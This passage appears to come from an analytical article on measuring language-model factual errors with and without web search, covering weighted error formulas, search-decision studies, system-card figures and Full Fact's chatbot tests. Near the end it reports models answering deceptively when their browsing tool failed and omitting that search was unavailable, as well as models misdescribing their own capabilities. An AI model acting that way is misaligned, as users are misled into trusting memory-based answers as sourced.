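| Poor source | No page the model received contains the answer, or the page is outdated or unreliable |
| Misreading | A page contains the answer, but the model gives a different one |
| Unsupported citation | The answer may be right, but the cited page doesn't contain it |

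A mistake in the user's question can lead to a bad search query. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a February 2026 test in which six models with web search answered questions about BBC News reports in six languages. Questions that contained a mistaken name were harder to answer correctly. A closed-book test with false premises can show whether a model notices such mistakes from memory, but not whether it would notice them after reading a page that contradicts them.

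The retrieval system can be the reason the sources are poor. In the IRB tests, a standard keyword search engine scored 75.6 out of 100 for ranking the right documents highly when the documents were in English, but 13.4 when the question was in English and the documents were not. The score for a system that matches by meaning fell less, from 69.4 to 50.2.

The evaluator can check whether an error came from misreading or from a poor source by giving the model the right page, as in the "oracle" condition described earlier. Unsupported citations need a separate check, because a grader that compares only the final answer with the reference won't detect them.

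### When closed-book rankings carry over

The repair and spoiling rates also determine whether the model that wins without search will win with it. Let *k* be a model's closed-book accuracy, *r* the share of its closed-book failures that search repairs, and *s* the share of its correct answers that search spoils. Its accuracy with search is

$$A_{\text{search}}=k(1-s)+(1-k)\,r .$$

If two models have the same *r* and *s*, search normally narrows the gap between them without changing their order. With a repair rate of 80% and a spoiling rate of 5%, a model that leads by 60% to 40% closed-book will lead by only 89% to 86% with search. The second model would match the first if it repaired 85% of its failures instead of 80%. When search works well, a small advantage in using it can therefore offset a large advantage in knowledge.

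Closed-book rankings should carry over best when every model receives the same kind of search results and the questions have short answers. The available data fit this. In the Chinese SimpleQA comparison, the order hardly changed. On the single-step IRB questions, the correlation between the eight models' rankings with and without retrieval is about 0.74. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 stayed first and second, and Llama 4 Scout stayed last, but Llama 3.3 fell from fourth to seventh. Third, fourth and fifth place with retrieval are only 0.6 points apart, so some of the changes in the middle are due to chance.

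The ranking from a test without tools is less likely to hold when models run their own searches. On BrowseComp, counting the best of four attempts, MiniMax M2.5 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 24 points without tools and by 3 with them. DeepSeek was a point ahead on average accuracy with tools. On HalluHard, GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 6 points without search but trailed it by 8 with search. The HalluHard comparison covers only one pair of models, and their answers also had to cite sources, which a short-answer test doesn't measure.

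A closed-book test can't usefully rank models on facts published after their cutoffs, because every model scores close to zero. With search, the best model scored 15 points higher than the worst on the new LiveBrowseComp questions.

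## Estimating errors in deployed use

Running the same questions with and without search shows how much search helps on those questions. A product's error rate also depends on what its users ask, how often the model searches, how well the search works and how long the answers are, because a long answer gives the model more chances to make a mistake. It also matters whether users check what they read.

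### A weighted sum

An evaluator can combine these factors by sorting questions into types and adding up the errors from each type:

$$E=\sum_i m_i\left[f_i\,e_i^{\text{search}}+(1-f_i)\,e_i^{\text{closed}}\right]$$

Here $m_i$ is the share of all questions that belong to type $i$, $f_i$ is how often the model searches on them, and the two $e_i$ terms are its error rates with search and from memory. The following example uses invented numbers and two types of question:

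| | Rare facts | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 10% | 90% |
| Closed-book error | 40% | 2% |
| How often the model searches | 70% | 20% |
| Error when search runs | 8% | 1% |
| Error rate for this type | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Contribution to the total | 1.76 points | 1.62 points |

The total is about 3.4%, less than a tenth of the 40% that a closed-book test of rare facts would report. A developer can use the same formula to compare improvements before paying for any of them:

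| Change | Total error |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4% |
| Halve closed-book error on rare facts, to 20% | 2.8% |
| Search on 90% of rare-fact questions | 2.7% |
| Halve closed-book error on everything else, to 1% | 2.7% |
| Halve the error with search on rare facts, to 4% | 3.1% |

Halving the closed-book error on rare facts helps about as much as searching for more of them. More searching may only require a change to the product's instructions, although each search takes time and costs money. Halving the much smaller error on all other questions helps just as much, because they make up most of the traffic, but a test of only rare facts wouldn't detect it.

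The example treats each answer as one statement. If each answer contained 20 statements, each with a 3.4% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, about half of all answers would contain at least one error. Real errors tend to cluster, since a model that confuses two people with the same name will get several details wrong at once. Clustering would concentrate the errors in fewer answers.

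Users who check answers reduce the harm. If they check 30% of the answers at random and catch 80% of the errors in those, 2.6% of all answers will still mislead someone, instead of 3.4%. In practice, people probably check the answers that look doubtful, so they may miss errors such as invented dates, which look much like real ones.

### Why the inputs are hard to measure

The developer can't take the 40% in the example from a published benchmark, because benchmark makers usually choose hard questions, often by adversarial filtering. The developer instead needs a random sample of the questions the product's users ask.

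A bigger difficulty is that the model chooses when to search. Take 1,000 of the rare-fact questions. The model would get 400 of them wrong from memory, and it searches on 700. The total error depends on which 700 it picks:

| How the model chooses | Wrong answers among the 300 it gives from memory | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 120 | 3.4% |
| Searches on every question it would get wrong | 0 | 2.2% |
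| Searches on every question it would get right | 300 | 5.2% |

The search rate and the closed-book error are the same in every row, but the worst total is more than twice the best. (The table keeps the error with search at 8%, although that error would probably rise if the model searched mainly on hard questions.) The closed-book error in the formula should therefore be the error on the questions the model answers without searching. After launch, the developer can measure this by grading the answers whose logs show no search. Before launch, the developer needs to know how well the model judges its own memory.

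The benefit of search also varies with the question. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that tools raised MiniMax M2.5's score by 28.5 points on BrowseComp but by only 5.8 on Humanity's Last Exam. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes two ways a tool can make a model fail a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. The model may find a page that contradicts what it correctly remembers, or it may find nothing and reply that it has insufficient information.

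### Do models search when they need to?

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested this on five commercial products, each with its developer's own search tool. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about widely known facts and 200 about news from November 17 and 18, 2025, which the researchers believed was after the models' cutoffs. One news question was which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Models could abstain on any question by choosing "not enough information".

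A good model would answer the well-known questions from memory and search on the news questions. The table shows what four of the products did:

| Product | Abstained on news, no search tool | Searched on news | Searched on news, no time cue in the question | Searched on well-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 92% | 82% | 1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70% | 90% | 77% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 77% | 64% | 66% | 11% |
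| Mistral Small | 43% | 20% | 2% | 0% |

The table leaves out Gemini 2.5 Flash because the researchers' software recorded a search on every question, whether or not one had taken place. They didn't verify the search record for Claude 3.5 Haiku either, so that model's figures are doubtful.

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast chose well when to search on these questions, but Mistral Small did not. It did not search on 152 news questions and abstained on 90 of them, even though its search tool could have found the answer. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39.

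The wording of the questions explains part of the pattern. About 58% of the news questions contained a time cue such as "2025" or "recent", compared with one of the 200 well-known ones. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the news questions with a cue and Grok 4 Fast on 99%, but both searched less without one. Questions about rare facts, such as a minor footballer's birthplace, usually have no time cue.

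The study also leaves out the questions that matter most for the estimate, which are about older, obscure facts that a model may half remember. Closed-book tests mostly ask about such facts, and a model may be worse at detecting that it needs to search for them. The study instead asked well-known questions, at least 98.5% of which each of the five products got right without search, and questions about news that was supposed to be entirely new to them.

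### Does abstaining predict searching?

Artificial Analysis has suggested that well-calibrated models are suited to tool use. This is plausible, because a model whose confidence matches its accuracy can search when its confidence is low. If so, a model's abstentions in a closed-book test should predict its searches in a product.

The evidence from Pathirage and Srijomkwan is mostly against a simple link between how often a model abstains without search and how often it searches when it can. Without search, GPT-5 mini and Mistral Small abstained on similar shares of the news questions (50% and 43%), but when search was available, GPT-5 mini used it on 92% and Mistral Small on 20%. Mistral Small's many abstentions suggest that a model can detect a gap in its knowledge and still not search for the answer.

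This comparison is flawed because a software error kept GPT-5 mini from receiving an instruction meant for every model, which was to search only for current information or for obscure facts it didn't know. Grok 4 Fast received the instruction and still searched on 90% of the news questions, so the instruction alone doesn't explain Mistral Small's low rate. Four products, one of them with doubtful data, are also too few to estimate a correlation. Abstention is also only a rough sign of calibration.

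An evaluator could test this better question by question, asking each one several times without search, then turning search on and checking whether the model searches more often on the questions it had answered wrongly or inconsistently. The results would also supply the missing input for the weighted sum.

Training can break the link altogether. *AdaSearch* (2025) re-examined Search-R1, which trains a model to use search by rewarding correct final answers. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model searched on every query, even when it could have answered from memory. For such a model, $f_i$ is 1 and closed-book errors drop out of the formula, however often the model abstains in a closed-book test.

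*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* reports that search made models more accurate on questions that have an answer but worse at abstaining on those that don't, such as who will be president of the United States in 2075. The problem was worst in models trained to reason, with noisy search results, and in conversations with several turns. A high search rate therefore doesn't show good judgement unless the model also avoids searching when search can't help.

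Search rates also depend on a product's settings. With thinking off, the model in charge of the tools in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* often stopped at a plausible guess from memory without checking it. So a developer should measure search rates with the same thinking effort and instructions as the finished product.

### Measuring errors on real traffic

Another approach is to skip the formula and check a sample of real answers. OpenAI did a version of this for its August 2025 GPT-5 card. It ran its models, with browsing on, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and a grader model with web access looked for factual errors. OpenAI reported these results:

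| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

OpenAI has since replaced all of these models, but the method is still one of the most direct a developer has published. It accounts for the mix of questions, the model's own decisions to search and the length of its answers, but it doesn't show how many errors users caught.

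The first two columns give the share of claims that were incorrect and the share of responses that contained a major error. gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong, or roughly one for every three responses, but fewer than one response in 20 contained a major error. So either most of the incorrect claims were minor, or some responses contained several major ones.

No single row gives ChatGPT's error rate, because the product at the time sent some questions to gpt-5-main and others to gpt-5-thinking. It also switched to smaller versions when a user reached a usage limit. If a quarter of all claims had come from gpt-5-thinking and the rest from gpt-5-main, the combined error rate would have been about 8.3%.

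The grader is the weakest part. Human reviewers agreed with it only 75% of the time on whether the claims it had picked out were true, though OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the reviewers did. Even a small bias in the grader can greatly distort the estimated error rate when errors are rare. If it wrongly fails 3% of correct claims, a product that makes no errors will appear to have an error rate of 3%. The comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute rates because the same grader assessed every model.

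OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, introduced GPT-5.2 and gave new figures for GPT-5 Thinking. According to Aigazine, a news site that summarised the card's results, 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect and 7.3% of its responses contained a major error. The first rate had fallen by three quarters since August, and the second had risen by half. A change in the model alone is unlikely to explain both. OpenAI had probably changed the prompts, the grader or the definition of an error, so rates from different cards are not a reliable record of progress.

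Small improvements are also hard to detect on real traffic. To tell an error rate of 3.4% from one of 2.8%, an evaluator would need to grade about 6,400 answers from each version of the product. Developers therefore still need tests that concentrate on difficult questions.

### Why 9.6% and 47% are not comparable

The gap between gpt-5-main's 47% error share on SimpleQA and its 9.6% reflects three differences. SimpleQA's questions are obscure and filtered for difficulty, while the 9.6% comes from ordinary conversations. The 47% is a share of questions, while the 9.6% is a share of all the claims in the answers, including easy ones. Browsing was also off in the first test and on in the second. People often compare the two figures as if this last difference explained the whole gap and search had cut errors by four fifths.

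The same card contains evidence that the first two changes can produce a gap this large on their own. OpenAI tested its models on prompts from two public sets that call for long answers. LongFact asks for detailed accounts of broad concepts or of particular objects, such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. The o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them online in batches of ten. With browsing off, OpenAI found these shares of incorrect claims:

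| Model, browsing off | LongFact concepts | LongFact objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| o3 | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |

In tests without web access, gpt-5-thinking's error rate was 40% on SimpleQA, 11 times its rate on FActScore and 36 times its rate on LongFact concepts. Its FActScore error rate without browsing was also lower than its 4.5% rate on ChatGPT prompts with browsing, although the two tests used different graders.

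These rates are low partly because a model writing a biography can leave out details, such as the date of a minor award, that a SimpleQA question may ask for. Notable people are also easier to write about accurately than obscure ones.

To measure the effect of browsing, an evaluator has to keep the prompts and the unit of measurement the same. OpenAI did this by running the long-answer prompts with browsing on and off. It reported that o3 made over five times as many factual errors as gpt-5-thinking in both settings, so gpt-5-thinking's advantage did not depend on browsing.

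### Errors that users flagged

OpenAI's GPT-6 system cards instead use conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, answer them, and counted how often the new response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings. OpenAI was still using flagged conversations in late October, in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

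OpenAI picked these real user prompts for being prone to errors, so they can't replace the 2025 measure. Users also flag only the errors they notice, so the test may miss the mistakes that are most likely to mislead people. Choosing conversations in which earlier models failed favours later models, as adversarial filtering does. If GPT-5.6 Sol produced some of the flagged errors, part of Astra's lead over it comes from the selection.

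OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also gives results on an "internal hallucination benchmark" of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This benchmark probably measures false claims about what the model can do, not errors about the world. The announcement lists it under alignment and reports that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities, which is close to the ratio of the two figures, 2.9.

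Forlini (2026) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed Astra's figure from 4.2% to 2% within hours of publishing it, and changed it back by the next day. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune that the system card gave barely any detail about the benchmark and did not state the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't tell how much of the change could be due to chance.

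### Full Fact's tests of chatbots

Independent testers can't sample a company's traffic, but they can ask its chatbots questions that matter to the public. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its staff then marked repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

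Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that no model repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases a model's answers were inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

Most closed-book tests would miss these faults, because each question has one stable answer and evaluators often ask it only once. A model could therefore do well on SimpleQA and still give a Scottish user the English rules on a benefit. Full Fact chose only 22 questions, based on their public importance, so the results show what kinds of error occur but can't be used to estimate an overall error rate.

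In August, Full Fact (2026) also reported that several models gave misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims circulating online. They did so both before and after Full Fact published articles on the subject. If a chatbot can search but still makes an error after a correction is online, it did not search, did not find the correction or did not use it. Better memory would not fix this, because the claims were too recent to be in the training data.

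### A defence of GPT-5.5

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 earlier in 2026, it had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience, at 57%, but also a guess rate of 86%, according to The Decoder. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had a guess rate of only 36%.

An OpenAI employee defended the result in an online discussion, mainly by arguing that the test has no web search, while OpenAI trains its models to use search in ChatGPT, its coding tool and the API. The employee did not cite an error rate with search and was curious to see one. The employee is right that 37% is not ChatGPT's error rate. How much search would reduce the 37% figure depends on whether GPT-5.5 searches on the questions it would otherwise guess at, and a model that rarely abstains may fail to identify those questions.

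The employee also objected that the test gives no credit for a hedge such as "I think it's X, but I'm not sure". This is a fair criticism, especially since Artificial Analysis asks for just the answer, which leaves little room to hedge. Another objection was that a model that asks more clarifying questions will score better, even if it is just as likely to invent something once the user replies. This could affect the results, but probably only slightly, because the test's makers tried to remove ambiguous questions.

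Two of the employee's other points are less convincing. The employee argued that people should verify anything important whenever the error rate is above 1%, whether it is 30% or 70%. This is sensible advice, but users don't always follow it, and more errors go unnoticed when the rate is higher. The employee also cited steady improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 on an internal test built from ChatGPT prompts that had previously led to hallucinations. Like the flagged conversations, those prompts favour later models. The employee acknowledged that Anthropic had done better on AA-Omniscience and hoped that OpenAI would catch up.

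### Where closed-book results apply most directly

The defence doesn't cover products that have no search, which include many built on an API. For these products, $f_i$ is 0 in the formula, and the total is the average closed-book error across question types, weighted by how often users ask each type. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI notes that many API queries don't use browsing tools, and gives this as a reason for reducing errors when its models rely on their own knowledge. A model that runs offline on a phone, or inside a network without web access, also answers from its own knowledge unless the developer supplies documents. The developer still has to test the model on questions like those users ask.

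A product with search can also lose it without the user noticing, so the user gets a closed-book answer and believes it came from the web. OpenAI tested its models with the browsing tool switched off or returning errors. In the GPT-5 card, o3 responded deceptively 61% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 11%. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the model tasks that normally need a search while the search tool was unavailable, and counted how often the final message did not mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as Astra.

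Closed-book results also matter for long answers with many statements that nobody checks. At gpt-5-thinking's long-answer error rates without browsing, a report with 200 factual statements would contain two to seven wrong ones, compared with 12 to 48 at o3's rates. For this use, a long-answer test with browsing off is a better guide than SimpleQA, because the model chooses which facts to include, as it would in a real report. A short-answer test is more informative when the user asks for specific details that the model can't leave out, such as a table of founding dates.
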